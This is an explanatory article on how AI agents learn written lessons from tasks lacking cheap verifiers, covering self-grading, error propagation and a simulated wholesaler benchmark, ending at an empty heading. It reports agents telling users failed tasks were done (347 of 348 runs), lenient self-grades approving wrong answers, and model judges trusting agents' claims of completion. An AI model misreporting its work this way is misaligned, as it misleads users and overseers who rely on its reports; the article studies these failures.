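# How AI agents can learn safely from tasks whose results cannot be cheaply checked

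## What agents store and why unchecked lessons cause trouble

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work on a task in many steps. The model reads a request, calls tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, reads the results and picks the next action. Many agents now write down lessons from their work and reuse them on later tasks. In programming, a test can often show within seconds whether the work succeeded, so a bad lesson has a fair chance of being noticed. Open-ended writing, research, negotiation and advice have no such test. Their results come late, if at all, and partly reflect luck, so an agent can keep using a wrong lesson for a long time before anyone notices.

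### How an agent learns while its model stays fixed

What a language model does depends on its weights (the numbers that training sets) and on its context (the text in front of it at that moment). Between one task and the next the weights usually stay the same, and a new session starts with an empty context. An agent that learns without retraining therefore has to learn through text, in a loop:

1. The agent works on a task until it finishes or gives up. One such complete attempt is an *episode*.
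2. A test, a person or a model labels the episode a success or a failure.
3. The model reads back over the episode and proposes a general statement to guide later ones. Until the system accepts it for use, this is a *candidate lesson*.
4. The program saves the lesson in a text store.
5. When a similar task arrives, the program finds the lesson and places it in the model's context, where the model reads it along with the request.

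*Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) is an early and influential version of this loop. It has an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that turns the score into written advice for the next try. It solved 91% of the programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without reflection.

Commercial products now run versions of the same loop. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a feature called auto memory that is on by default in local sessions. The model selects what to record, mostly the user's corrections and preferences, and the program loads the start of the notes index into every new conversation. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a related feature called "dreaming", which reviews past sessions on a schedule, extracts patterns and rewrites the agents' memory. The developer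 chooses whether those changes take effect automatically or only after human review.

### Records and lessons

The store can hold two kinds of text. A *record* describes what happened in an episode, without drawing conclusions. A *lesson* is a general statement that the model draws from one or more episodes. In an example from *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a user corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the agent condenses this into "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY." The three dated corrections are records, and the preference is a lesson.

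*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) defines a record as a triple (τ, e, y), where τ is the task, e the sequence of actions and observations, and y the outcome. It defines a lesson as s = φ(H), where H is a set of records and φ is the step in which the model generalises from them. In that step, the model must judge which details mattered and when the pattern will hold again, and it can judge wrongly even when every record is accurate. For example, all three date corrections may have concerned letters to a British office, while the user writes dates the American way everywhere else.

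Even an accurate record can cause trouble, because an agent that treats a record of bad work as an example to follow may repeat the work. Records do at least let someone go back and check what happened. But Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period and keeps memory files until the user or the model edits them, so a lesson can easily remain after the evidence for it is gone.

### What a cheap verifier does in the loop

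A *cheap verifier* is a quick, reliable and inexpensive check of whether a task was done well, such as a software test. It labels the episode a success or failure at step 2, before the model writes the lesson, so the label shapes what the lesson says. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) explains that ReasoningBank, a published memory system, uses one writing instruction for successful episodes and another for failed ones. If the label is wrong, the model will explain a success that never happened or look for a mistake in sound work.

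When no verifier is easy to run, the label is often a *self-grade*, the model's own judgment of its episode, made without knowing the true answer.

Even when an episode is labeled correctly, the lesson drawn from it can be wrong. A failed test shows that the code is wrong but not why, and *Honest Lying* (2026) points out that Reflexion assumes the model's diagnosis is causally correct. *Hippo* (2026) gives an example from tasks on GitLab, a site for hosting code. One task asked for the repositories with more than 100 stars to which a user had contributed. The reference answer was "N/A", and the model that wrote the lessons could see it. Its lesson advised returning "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold, but gave no verified way to check whether any did. The agent then retrieved this lesson in three related tasks and answered "N/A" each time, although the right answers named repositories.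 It failed all eight attempts at each task. After the developers changed how the system wrote lessons, a new lesson told the agent to open the project list, sort by stars and check the counts, and the agent succeeded in all eight attempts at each of the same three tasks.

The developers could see this because their benchmark came with reference answers. Without those answers, "N/A" would have looked like a valid answer, and the agent might have stored three more episodes supporting the bad lesson.

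### How a stored error spreads

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured this kind of spread over long runs of three agents, all using GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and one identifies the type of attack in network traffic. Each agent started with a bank of 100 or 180 past tasks and then worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 new ones. For each new task, it retrieved the one to four most similar past tasks and read them as examples. The researchers varied the rule for adding finished tasks to the bank.

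| Rule for storing a finished task | Health records, accuracy | Driving, success rate | Network attacks, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Store everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Store what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Store what passes a check against the true answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The last rule stands in for a careful human reviewer, so it gives the agent an easy way to check results. Every agent did better with this rule than with its starting bank alone. Agents did worse storing everything than storing nothing, although the difference on network attacks is negligible. The third row is closest to the situation of an agent without a verifier. Its results are mixed, with a large gain on health records, almost no gain on network attacks, and a loss on driving.

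Xiong and colleagues trace the pattern to what they call *experience-following*. They found that the more closely a new task resembled the retrieved ones, the more closely the agent's output resembled the retrieved output. Copying helps when the retrieved example is good, but a bad example leads to *error propagation*: the agent repeats the error, the program stores the result, and the next similar task has two bad examples to draw on.

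The storage rules also change which tasks end up in the bank, so the table alone can't show that the errors did the damage. To test this on the driving agent, the researchers retrieved the same past tasks under each rule but replaced the agent's stored paths with the true ones. Under every rule, the agent immediately performed worse with its own paths than with the true ones. This gap widened over the run when the agent stored everything or stored what a language model approved. It narrowed under the strict rule, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent was doing slightly better with its own paths. The strict rule accepted any path within a set error limit, so a store can evidently hold small errors and still be useful.

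The researchers also added random noise (mean zero, variance 5) to the paths stored in the driving agent's starting memory bank, then ran the agent on the first 500 test cases. Performance fell quickly, even when the agent stored nothing new. No new errors could accumulate in that condition, so the agent was probably just imitating the bad examples it started with.

The quality of the check also matters when removing bad records from an agent's memory. In another experiment, the researchers deleted records whose past uses had gone badly on average. When they judged those uses against the true answers, accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged them, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. An unreliable grader can therefore delete good entries as well as admit bad ones. Deleting a bad entry may not be enough either, since its error can return through other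 records that the agent produced under its influence.

### Whether this holds for newer models and for written lessons

This 2025 result comes from models that are now old. Xiong and colleagues saw the same trends when they repeated parts of the driving experiment on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but those models are also far behind current ones. The agents in the study reused records directly, without first turning them into written lessons.

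*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found the same copying in six newer models. An agent completed a task with a tool, such as a calendar, and then got a second task of the same kind after the tool had changed without notice. In one set of tests, the documentation gave the range of permitted values but not their meaning. For example, it said that priority ran from 1 to 4 but not which end was urgent. Agents with no earlier experience succeeded 63% of the time. Experience from the current version of the tool raised that to 100%, and experience from before the change lowered it to 23%. In another set, agents could find complete documentation with one search, but those with outdated experience still failed on most tasks. In 347 of 348 failed runs, they told the user that the task was done. An agent that used such reports to label its own episodes would record nearly all of those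 failures as successes. The study did not test the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

The evidence on written lessons is more varied. Nakayashiki built 256 artificial situations, each with two tools of known reliability. In the key condition, a scripted run used the better tool and failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson about that run, and a fresh session of the same model, given both the lesson and the full log, then chose a tool for the next run. Averaged over eleven models, the fresh session picked the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when it saw an irrelevant note instead of the lesson. Six of the eleven models showed a clear effect. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never picked the worse tool after such a failure. This is encouraging, but those models could check the lesson against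 a log of at least 180 earlier runs of each tool, and a negotiating agent has no such log.

Two smaller experiments give a rough idea of how much harm wrong lessons do. Wang and colleagues tested one model on 30 tasks involving everyday apps. It succeeded on 40% of them when given useful lessons, 20% when given wrong lessons and 23% when given none. Useful lessons clearly helped, but wrong ones lowered success by only about one task in thirty, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) reports a larger effect in retail tasks chosen because the agent had retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed to be wrong. Removing the lesson reduced the share of runs that repeated the error it encouraged from 50% to 30%, and raised task success from 40% to 55%. Because of how the tasks were chosen, these figures show the effect of a wrong lesson once an agent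 retrieves it, but not how often that happens.

### How rarely systems check before they reuse

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 87 include validation, a check that a new entry must pass before it can influence the agent. Most of those 87 only filter entries at retrieval. By comparison, 269 works cover retrieval and 200 cover writing. Only 27 offer any way to roll back the effects of a bad entry.

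These are counts of publications, and the survey describes its collection as a map of the field, not a full census, so the numbers don't translate into a share of deployed systems. Validation in the survey means checking that an entry comes from a trusted source and that the permission behind it is still current. An entry could pass both checks and still be false. Checking whether a lesson is true is a further requirement, and I expect it to be rarer still.

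### Four lessons without a cheap verifier

Suppose that four agents have each just finished an episode and proposed a candidate lesson:

- **Writing.** An agent drafted a memo, and the client moved the last paragraph to the top. Candidate lesson: "this client wants the conclusion first".
- **Research.** An agent spent a week on variations of one approach, and none of them worked. Candidate lesson: "this line of ideas is not worth pursuing".
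- **Negotiation.** An agent selling used equipment opened above the price its owner hoped for, and the sale went well. Candidate lesson: "opening 15% above target gets a better price".
- **Advice.** A user followed an agent's suggestion to ask for more money and came back pleased. Candidate lesson: "tell people to negotiate a job offer before accepting".

Any of the four could be right, and no test comparable to a software test can show which one is before the next task arrives. The agent's builder can respond in four ways: store nothing, store the lesson on trial, store it narrowly, or ask a person. A lesson stored on trial is a *provisional lesson*, which has limited or no influence on the agent until evidence supports it. Storing a lesson narrowly means giving it a tight *scope*, the stated conditions under which it applies.

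After the client edits the memo, the agent could choose not to write a note. It could write a note but not use it while it watches what the client does with the next few drafts. It could write "in quarterly memos to this client, put the conclusion first", or it could ask the client.

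## Finding out what feedback a task will give

When a client moves one paragraph in an agent's draft, the agent can treat the lesson it draws as tentative and check it against the next few drafts. This works only if there are more drafts and the agent sees what the client does with them. The builder's first step is therefore to find out, for each kind of task, what the agent will learn about the results of its work and when.

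### Five questions about a task

Each of these questions can expose a different problem with the feedback.

1. **Will anything show whether the work succeeded?** If not, the outcome is *never observed*. For example, a user asks how to raise a painful subject with a parent, reads the answer and never returns.
2. **When will the result arrive?** Feedback is *late* if the agent will do more tasks of the same kind before it arrives. For example, an agent recommends a supplier in March, and the supplier first misses a delivery in June.
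3. **How much of the result is luck?** Feedback is *noisy* if good work often ends badly and poor work often ends well. For example, an agent asks far too much for a machine but happens to meet a buyer who needs one that day.
4. **Would the agent also have seen the result of a different choice?** Feedback is *one-sided* if it arrives only when the agent chooses one of the options. For example, a research agent drops a line of ideas and never finds out whether another week would have produced a result.
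5. **Does the result reward the right thing?** Feedback is *misleading* if work can score well while failing at its real purpose. For example, a manager praises a report for its clear writing and doesn't notice that its main figure is wrong.

One task can have several of these problems, as with the user who negotiated a job offer and came back pleased. The result took weeks and depended heavily on the employer. Users whose employers withdrew the offer may never have come back to say so, and a user's approval is a poor measure of whether advice was good. A seller's agent also gets incomplete feedback from a negotiation, because it rarely learns the most that the buyer would have paid.

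Builders can sometimes get better feedback by collecting a signal that already exists. *Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) uses the user's finished version of the work as its measure of what was right. The system suggests code to programmers at Tencent Cloud, waits until the programmer has moved on, and saves the code left in that spot. Programmers accepted 25.7% of the model's suggestions before it was trained on these finished versions, and 35.7% afterward. Acceptance doesn't prove that the code was right, and the system retrains the model instead of writing down lessons. But a memo-writing agent could collect feedback the same way by asking for the version that the client finally sent.

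### Kind and wicked environments

In 2001 the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished between kind and wicked learning environments, a distinction that Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer developed in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (2015). In a *kind* environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it connects outcomes to the right actions or judgments. In a *wicked* one, feedback is poor, misleading or missing.

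Hogarth describes a physician in an early 20th-century New York hospital who was famous for spotting typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues and predicted that they would develop the disease. He was always right because his unwashed hands were carrying typhoid from one patient to the next, so more experience could only make him more confident.

Hogarth and colleagues compare the setting in which someone learns with the setting in which they apply what they learned. For an agent, these are the episodes behind a lesson and the later tasks in which the agent retrieves it. The environment is kind if the two settings match apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. The researchers illustrate the systematic differences with a manager who hires people on a test score:

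- The manager never hired low scorers, so nobody knows how they would have performed.
- The pool of applicants has changed since the manager learned to trust the test.
- New hires get excellent mentors, who improve their performance whatever they scored.
- The manager goes by something unrelated to the job, such as physical appearance.

In this scheme, noise alone doesn't make an environment wicked. This matters because more episodes average out luck but may do nothing about a systematic difference. A hundred more patients would not have corrected the physician. Still, Hogarth and colleagues note that a very noisy kind environment can lead to worse predictions than some wicked ones. An agent that closes six sales a year, for example, may never collect enough of them to average out the luck.

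One of their wicked cases, the *hot stove effect*, applies to lessons about what to avoid. People who have a bad experience with an option stop choosing it, so they never get the evidence that might change their minds. Similarly, an agent that learns "this line of ideas is not worth pursuing" stops producing any evidence against that lesson. If it learns "opening 15% above target gets a better price", it can still produce further sales for someone to examine. When feedback is one-sided, a builder should therefore be slower to accept a lesson to avoid something than a lesson to do something.

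### When experience makes a judgment trustworthy

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments that exposed errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied how experts such as fire commanders make good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree about expertise and found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, give two conditions for skilled intuition:

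- The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that really do indicate what is going on or what will follow.
- The person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Infants developing an infection show early signs, and an experienced nurse has seen many such infants. A stock picker fails the first condition, because any public information that predicted the price would already have changed it. Expertise is still possible when luck affects the results. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a regular environment, since a skilled player can identify good bets without winning every hand.

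They also stress that professionals can be expert in one part of their work and poor in another. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. The same should hold for agents, so a builder needs to ask the five questions about each kind of judgment, not just once for the whole agent. For example, the client's edits can teach an agent where to put the conclusion of a memo but may teach it nothing about whether the conclusion was sound.

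An agent's confidence can't replace an analysis of what feedback a task will give. Kahneman and Klein explain that people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, regardless of its quality, so weak, repetitive evidence can make them very sure. An agent's lesson store can mislead it in the same way. If the agent writes five similar notes about one lucky sale, it may treat them in a later session as five separate pieces of evidence.

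These theories are about people. A language model differs in having a great deal of knowledge from training, so its lesson may be correct even when its own episodes could never have taught it that. The agent then has a plausible idea from elsewhere, and the builder should not count the episode as support for it.

### How a worthless rule can earn a good record

One-sided feedback can leave people confident in a rule that has no value. Einhorn and Hogarth modelled this argument formally in 1978 and summarised it in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981). An employer who trusts a selection test hires the people who pass and never sees how the others would have done. The employer therefore judges the test only by the people it selected, whose success also depends on how many applicants were capable to begin with, what share of applicants the employer hires, and how much the job itself helps those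 hired succeed.

Suppose 100 people apply for a job, 60 of them would do it well without help, and the manager hires 40. One company uses a useless test but gives new hires good mentors, who help half of those who would have failed to succeed instead. Another company offers no mentoring but uses a test that picks out capable people.

| | Useless test, with mentors | Useful test, no mentors |
|---|---|---|
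| People hired | 40 | 40 |
| Hired people who would succeed without help | 24 | 32 |
| Hired people who do succeed | 32 | 32 |
| **Success rate the manager sees** | **80%** | **80%** |
| People rejected | 60 | 60 |
| Rejected people who would have succeeded without help | 36 | 28 |
| Success rate among the rejected, which nobody sees | 60% | 47% |

Both managers see 32 successes out of 40 and conclude that their test works. To tell the tests apart, they would need to know how the rejected applicants would have done. The useful test separates a group with an 80% success rate from one with 47%, while the useless test produces two groups that would each have a 60% success rate without mentoring. Even without mentoring, a useless test would have a 90% success rate if 90 of the 100 applicants were capable.

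A sales agent with the lesson "only follow up with customers who reply within an hour" is in the same position. It puts all its effort into the fast repliers, many of whom buy, and never follows up with the others. If the agent counts each sale as evidence for the lesson, that evidence will grow whether or not reply speed predicts who will buy.

Einhorn and Hogarth compare this to what B. F. Skinner called "superstitious" behaviour. In the 1940s, Skinner fed pigeons at fixed intervals whatever they did, and the birds began to repeat the movements they happened to be making when food arrived. Barbara Levitt and James March later described *superstitious learning* in organisations, where people feel sure they have learned something but are wrong about which actions produced the results.

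An agent can test a lesson by sometimes acting against it, though its results will suffer if the lesson is right. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. Their larger tips then seem to prove him right. He could test his judgment by giving good service to some customers he expects to tip badly and poor service to some he expects to tip well. If his judgment is good, the experiment will lose him money. The formal model of one-sided feedback in a later section helps to decide when such a test is worthwhile.

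### Agents running a simulated business

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) tested recent models on a task whose feedback was both late and one-sided. Each model ran the buying desk of a simulated produce wholesaler for 90 days. Every morning, the model was given a status report and its own notebook in a new conversation. It could look up business records, place orders with suppliers and edit its notes.

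Two kinds of loss are hard to see in this business. When a product sells out, the records omit the shoppers who wanted it and left, so an empty shelf can look like weak demand. The wholesaler also supplies six restaurants and caterers. In some versions of the task, these customers order less after short deliveries, and three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short reduce a customer's orders by two-thirds. The model can prevent this by switching on emergency cover, which buys the missing goods locally at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

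The researchers built six businesses and ran each in three versions: a normal one, one in which customers react to short deliveries, and one in which, in addition, the cheapest supplier becomes unreliable from day 21. All three versions look identical to the model on the first morning. Sixteen models attempted each of the 18 tasks three times, which produced 859 valid runs. For comparison, the researchers also ran a fixed buying rule that orders according to the last two weeks of sales, corrected for empty shelves. The table gives average profit per 90-day run for this rule and five of the models.

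| Buyer | All tasks | Normal version | Versions where customers react |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| Grok 4.7 | −$4,722 | $5,711 | −$9,939 |

Only the top three models beat the fixed rule on average, and none beat it in every run. A scripted expert, which covers all customers from the first day and holds more stock, made $10,795. Delayed losses account for much of the difference between models. Claude Opus 5.5 came within $650 of the fixed rule in the normal version but fell almost $8,000 behind it when customers reacted.

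The feedback about empty shelves was repairable, because the records do include how many hours each product was out of stock. With a 16-hour selling day, a buyer can estimate demand as

estimated demand = amount sold × 16 / (16 − hours out of stock).

If the shop sold 9,000 grams and the shelf was empty for 8 hours, shoppers probably wanted about 18,000 grams. When the shelf is empty all day, the formula can't be used to estimate demand, and the only way to learn about it is to stock the product.

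Customer losses were harder to work out. Bansal and colleagues examined 323 runs by nine of the models in the versions where customers react. In 69 of them (21.4%), the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own short deliveries. It made that connection and then protected all six customers within three mornings in only 12 runs (3.7%). These shares probably understate what the models understood, since in some runs the model had cover in place early and so had little loss to notice. Gemini 4 Argon was covering every customer by day 14, and GPT-6 Astra nearly every one.

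A lesson can fit the evidence and still be wrong. In the normal version of one business, Grok 4.7 noted that eight days of history gave no sign that short deliveries reduced later orders, and it left emergency cover off, which did no harm. It reached the same conclusion in the version where customers react to short deliveries, but eight days was too short to reveal an effect that builds over weeks. The unprotected customers' orders fell to between 11% and 20% of their usual volume, and on the last day the model's notes still described customers' sensitivity as unverified.

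One run of Gemini 4 Argon did better by comparing customers. It had protected two customers on day 2 and left the other four exposed. On day 10 it found that the exposed customers' orders had roughly halved while the protected ones had kept buying as before, and it protected the remaining four that morning. This is the experiment the waiter would have to run, although the model seems to have come across it in the course of its work.

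The models often wrote correct notes but didn't follow them. The researchers found 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written, after a week of empty shelves, that it should stock more of a product, but the models raised their orders in only eight. When the researchers replayed those episodes using the orders described in the notes, the value of the business rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. So better feedback and better lessons won't be enough if the agent doesn't act on them.

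These results all come from one kind of simulated business, and Bansal and colleagues chose tasks in which delayed effects were large enough to hurt profits. The results also concern learning within a single 90-day run. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by having it continue from points in archived runs, then tested it on a business it had not seen. The trained model protected customers more consistently than the untrained one, but the gain in profit was uncertain. The simulated agents also had an advantage over many real ones, because the lost orders eventually appeared in the records, where a patient buyer could find them.

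### What a trial needs

A trial compares a lesson's prediction with the outcome, so the outcome has to arrive eventually. If it arrives late, the agent can still run a trial, but the builder has to schedule the review for after the effect would have appeared. If the outcome is noisy, the trial needs more episodes. If the feedback is one-sided, the agent needs to take the other option in some episodes.

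Misleading feedback makes a trial harmful because every good score appears to support a lesson that may be wrong. The builder has to find a better measure or proceed as if there were no feedback.

When nobody will ever observe the outcome, a lesson's trial cannot end. A month without complaints is not grounds for accepting the lesson, because silence from users who never return is not evidence. That leaves three options: refuse the lesson, limit it to a scope so narrow that an error does little damage, or ask a person. Asking helps only if that person has a basis for judging. A client knows whether they want the conclusion to come first. On other matters, a person who has also never seen the outcomes may be guessing as much as the agent. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found poor performance among experienced personnel selectors, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts.

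| Feedback | Can a trial settle the lesson? | Safeguards available |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and accurate | Yes, within a few tasks | Test the lesson on the next tasks and remove it if it fails |
| Late | Yes, after the delay has passed | Keep the lesson provisional, set a review date later than the expected effect, and save the records needed for the review |
| Noisy | Yes, with enough episodes | Keep the lesson provisional and decide in advance how many results to collect |
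| One-sided | Only if the agent sometimes takes the other option | Compare both options where a mistake is cheap; otherwise refuse the lesson, narrow its scope or ask a person |
| Misleading | No, since good scores may support a bad lesson | Find a better measure; otherwise refuse the lesson, narrow its scope or ask someone who can judge the real goal |
| Never observed | No | Refuse the lesson, narrow its scope or ask a person with a sound basis for judging |

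## How far to trust the model's own grade

When a task doesn't provide feedback that is both quick and accurate, systems usually substitute a model's judgment, often of its own work, and store lessons based on that judgment.

### Learning from self-judged episodes

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) make the best case for this practice in *ReasoningBank*. Their system shows the judge the user's request, the agent's actions, the final state of the web page and the agent's reply. The judge writes out its reasoning and ends with "success" or "failure". Depending on that verdict, the system uses either its instruction for writing lessons from successes or the one for failures. It writes up to three lessons per episode and stores them all without a further check.

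The agent improved with every model the researchers tried. On 684 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of jobs on working copies of shopping, forum and code-hosting sites, its success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the shopping tasks, adding lessons from attempts the agent itself had judged to be failures raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate to 49.7%, from 46.5% with lessons from successes alone.

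Ouyang and colleagues also used the 187 shopping tasks to test how much the judge's mistakes mattered. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as judge, agreed with the true outcome 72.7% of the time. The researchers then simulated better and worse judges by randomly flipping between 0% and 50% of the true labels. The agent did best with perfect labels, but its success rate was similar for all simulated judges between 70% and 90% accurate. They concluded that the method is robust to noise in the judge.

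That is good evidence about random errors, but a real judge's errors may not be random. If a random flip spoils one label, the next similar episode will probably be labeled correctly, and the two lessons will at least conflict. A real judge that misjudges a certain kind of page may do so every time, so the agent collects several consistent but wrong lessons. Random flips also mark successes as failures as readily as the reverse, while real judges tend to err in one direction.

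*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured that tendency by testing 27 models as judges of 1,019 runs in which agents operated computers and phones. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement. The judges were far more likely to accept a failed run than to reject a successful one, especially when the agent announced that it had finished. They relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. On 284 hard cases, mostly runs on which the human labellers had disagreed, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%, which is close to chance.

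ReasoningBank's gains have also proved hard to reproduce with a stronger agent. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested it on WebArena with GPT-5-mini, which succeeded on 54.8% of tasks without memory. ReasoningBank added 1.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23). The benchmark presents its tasks roughly from easy to hard, and when the researchers shuffled them, the agent did 4.5 points worse than with no memory. Bad grades can't explain the loss, because the researchers found model judges too noisy and gave the system the true outcome of every episode instead. Three identical runs of ReasoningBank on the shopping tasks differed by up to 3.2 points, so an experiment that varied the judge's accuracy on those tasks could miss a modest effect.

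### Comparing self-grades with hidden answers

The most direct measure of a grader's reliability is its *leniency*, the share of wrong results it marks as right. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) measured leniency on factual questions. A model answered each question, graded its own answer without seeing the reference answer, and stored the answer with its grade. The researchers compared the grades with the reference answers only afterward.

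Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4-mini 54% and GPT-5.4 41%, with 95% confidence intervals of about five percentage points either side. The researchers warn against ranking the models on these figures, because they didn't check the answers in the same way for each one. Even the figure for a single model is rough. In a set of 300 Haiku answers used for further tests, the model had approved 144, but only 15 of those were right, so it had approved at least 45% of its wrong answers in that set.

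GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model when the researchers chose it, approved two in five of its own mistakes. Newer models are stronger than those the researchers chose and may judge their own answers better.

### How many wrong episodes pass

Leniency alone doesn't tell a builder how many of the approved episodes are bad. That also depends on how often the agent fails. Let *w* be the share of episodes that went wrong, *ℓ* the grader's leniency and *s* the share of right episodes that it passes. Then

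share of passing episodes that are wrong = *wℓ* / (*wℓ* + (1 − *w*)*s*).

Suppose a grader passes 41% of wrong episodes, which is GPT-5.4's measured leniency on factual questions, and 90% of right ones, which is an assumption. If 40 of 100 episodes went wrong, about 16 wrong episodes and 54 right ones pass, so 23% of the passing episodes are wrong. If 70 went wrong, about 29 wrong episodes and 27 right ones pass, so 52% of the passing episodes are wrong. The table repeats the calculation for all three measured leniencies, keeping the assumed 90%.

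| Episodes that went wrong | Leniency 31% | Leniency 41% | Leniency 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| 40% | 19% | 23% | 29% |
| 70% | 45% | 52% | 58% |

Within this range, the agent's failure rate matters more than the choice of grader. An agent that nearly always succeeds can store what it approves with little risk, but about half of the attempts approved by an agent that usually fails, and so has the most to learn, are failures.

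The grader also rejects some correct episodes. In the example with 40 failures, it rejects about 24 wrong episodes and 6 right ones, so a fifth of the episodes it rejects are sound. A system like ReasoningBank would then write lessons warning the agent against something that worked, and the hot stove effect tends to keep such lessons in place.

These figures give the share of episodes that were labeled wrongly. The share of wrong lessons can differ, because a failed episode can still yield harmless advice and a model can draw a bad lesson from a real success.

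### How reuse spreads the inflation

Asadolahi and colleagues describe two ways in which an inflated grade does more damage as the agent reuses its store. The first applies when the system prefers entries with high scores. In their model, the chance of retrieving an entry is proportional to e^(*Q*/*T*), where *Q* is its stored score and a smaller *T* means a stronger preference for high scores. Suppose a store holds 60 right entries and 40 wrong ones, and *T* is 0.5. If the right entries score 1 and the wrong ones 0, the wrong ones make up 8% of retrievals. If a lenient grader scores every entry 1, the wrong ones make up 40%.

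The second way can occur even when the system retrieves entries by similarity alone. If the agent sees their grades, it may trust wrong entries more because they passed.

The researchers looked for this second effect in an agent that answered 1,534 questions from the BIRD benchmark by writing database queries. Before answering each question, the agent read the four most similar past episodes with their self-grades. It failed 32% of the time when none of the four contained a wrong answer that it had graded as right, and 61% of the time when all four did. Some of that gap could arise because hard questions resemble other hard questions. The pattern persisted within each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels, but those levels are broad.

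On this task, the grader's leniency was 76%, and it passed 90% of right answers. With the agent's 32% failure rate on a clean store, the formula above predicts that 28% of approved episodes will be wrong. But those episodes then raise the failure rate, which the researchers estimate as

failure rate = 0.32 + 0.38 × share of approved episodes that are wrong.

When 28% of the stored episodes are wrong, the failure rate rises to 43%, and 39% of newly approved episodes are wrong. Repeating the two steps raises that share to 43%, then 44%, and it settles at about 45%. The researchers found that 42% of the episodes in the actual store were wrong. The loop therefore made the store much worse than a single round of grading would have, but the share of wrong episodes levelled off. In the model, an agent that depended more heavily on its past episodes could keep getting worse until nearly everything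 it trusted was wrong.

Even so, the agent with self-graded memory answered 54.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 52.4% for the same agent without memory. A memory can still help a little when two-fifths of its trusted entries are wrong, at least on tasks where many past queries can be partly reused.

### Second judges, recalibration and outside evidence

An obvious remedy is to check with another model. Asadolahi and colleagues tried this on the 300 Haiku answers, lowering an answer's score when a second check cast doubt on it. They then measured the correlation between the scores and the truth, where 0 means the scores carry no information and 1 means they are perfect.

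| Second check | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| None (Haiku's own grades) | 0.22 |
| Recalibrating all scores by one rule | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT judges | 0.27 |
| Majority vote of the three | 0.21 |
| Haiku answering again several times | 0.28 |
| Looking up evidence for each answer | 0.81 |

The judges from another company helped little because they tended to be wrong about the same answers. Averaging their votes couldn't remove mistakes they shared, and when all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. This result comes from one set of difficult questions, chosen from a field where a model either knows the fact or doesn't, so second judges may do better on work they can reason through.

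Recalibration fails because if a right answer and a wrong one both score 0.9, any rule based only on the score will change both by the same amount. Subtracting 0.2 from every score lowers the agent's stated confidence but leaves the same answers at the top.

Looking up evidence worked because it brought in information the first grader didn't have. For the database agent, the researchers used three signs of trouble that don't require knowing the right answer: the query crashed or gave inconsistent results, it returned nothing when the question implied there should be a result, or it searched for a name that wasn't in the question. These signs missed many wrong episodes, but 90% of the episodes they flagged were wrong. Marking those episodes as untrustworthy raised accuracy from 54.0% to 56.9%, averaged over two runs.

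A check can be useful even if it misses most errors, as long as its warnings are usually right. If demoting a bad entry gains *g* and demoting a good one loses *h*, demotion helps on average when the fraction of correct warnings is above *h*/(*g* + *h*), which is half when *g* and *h* are equal.

### What true labels add

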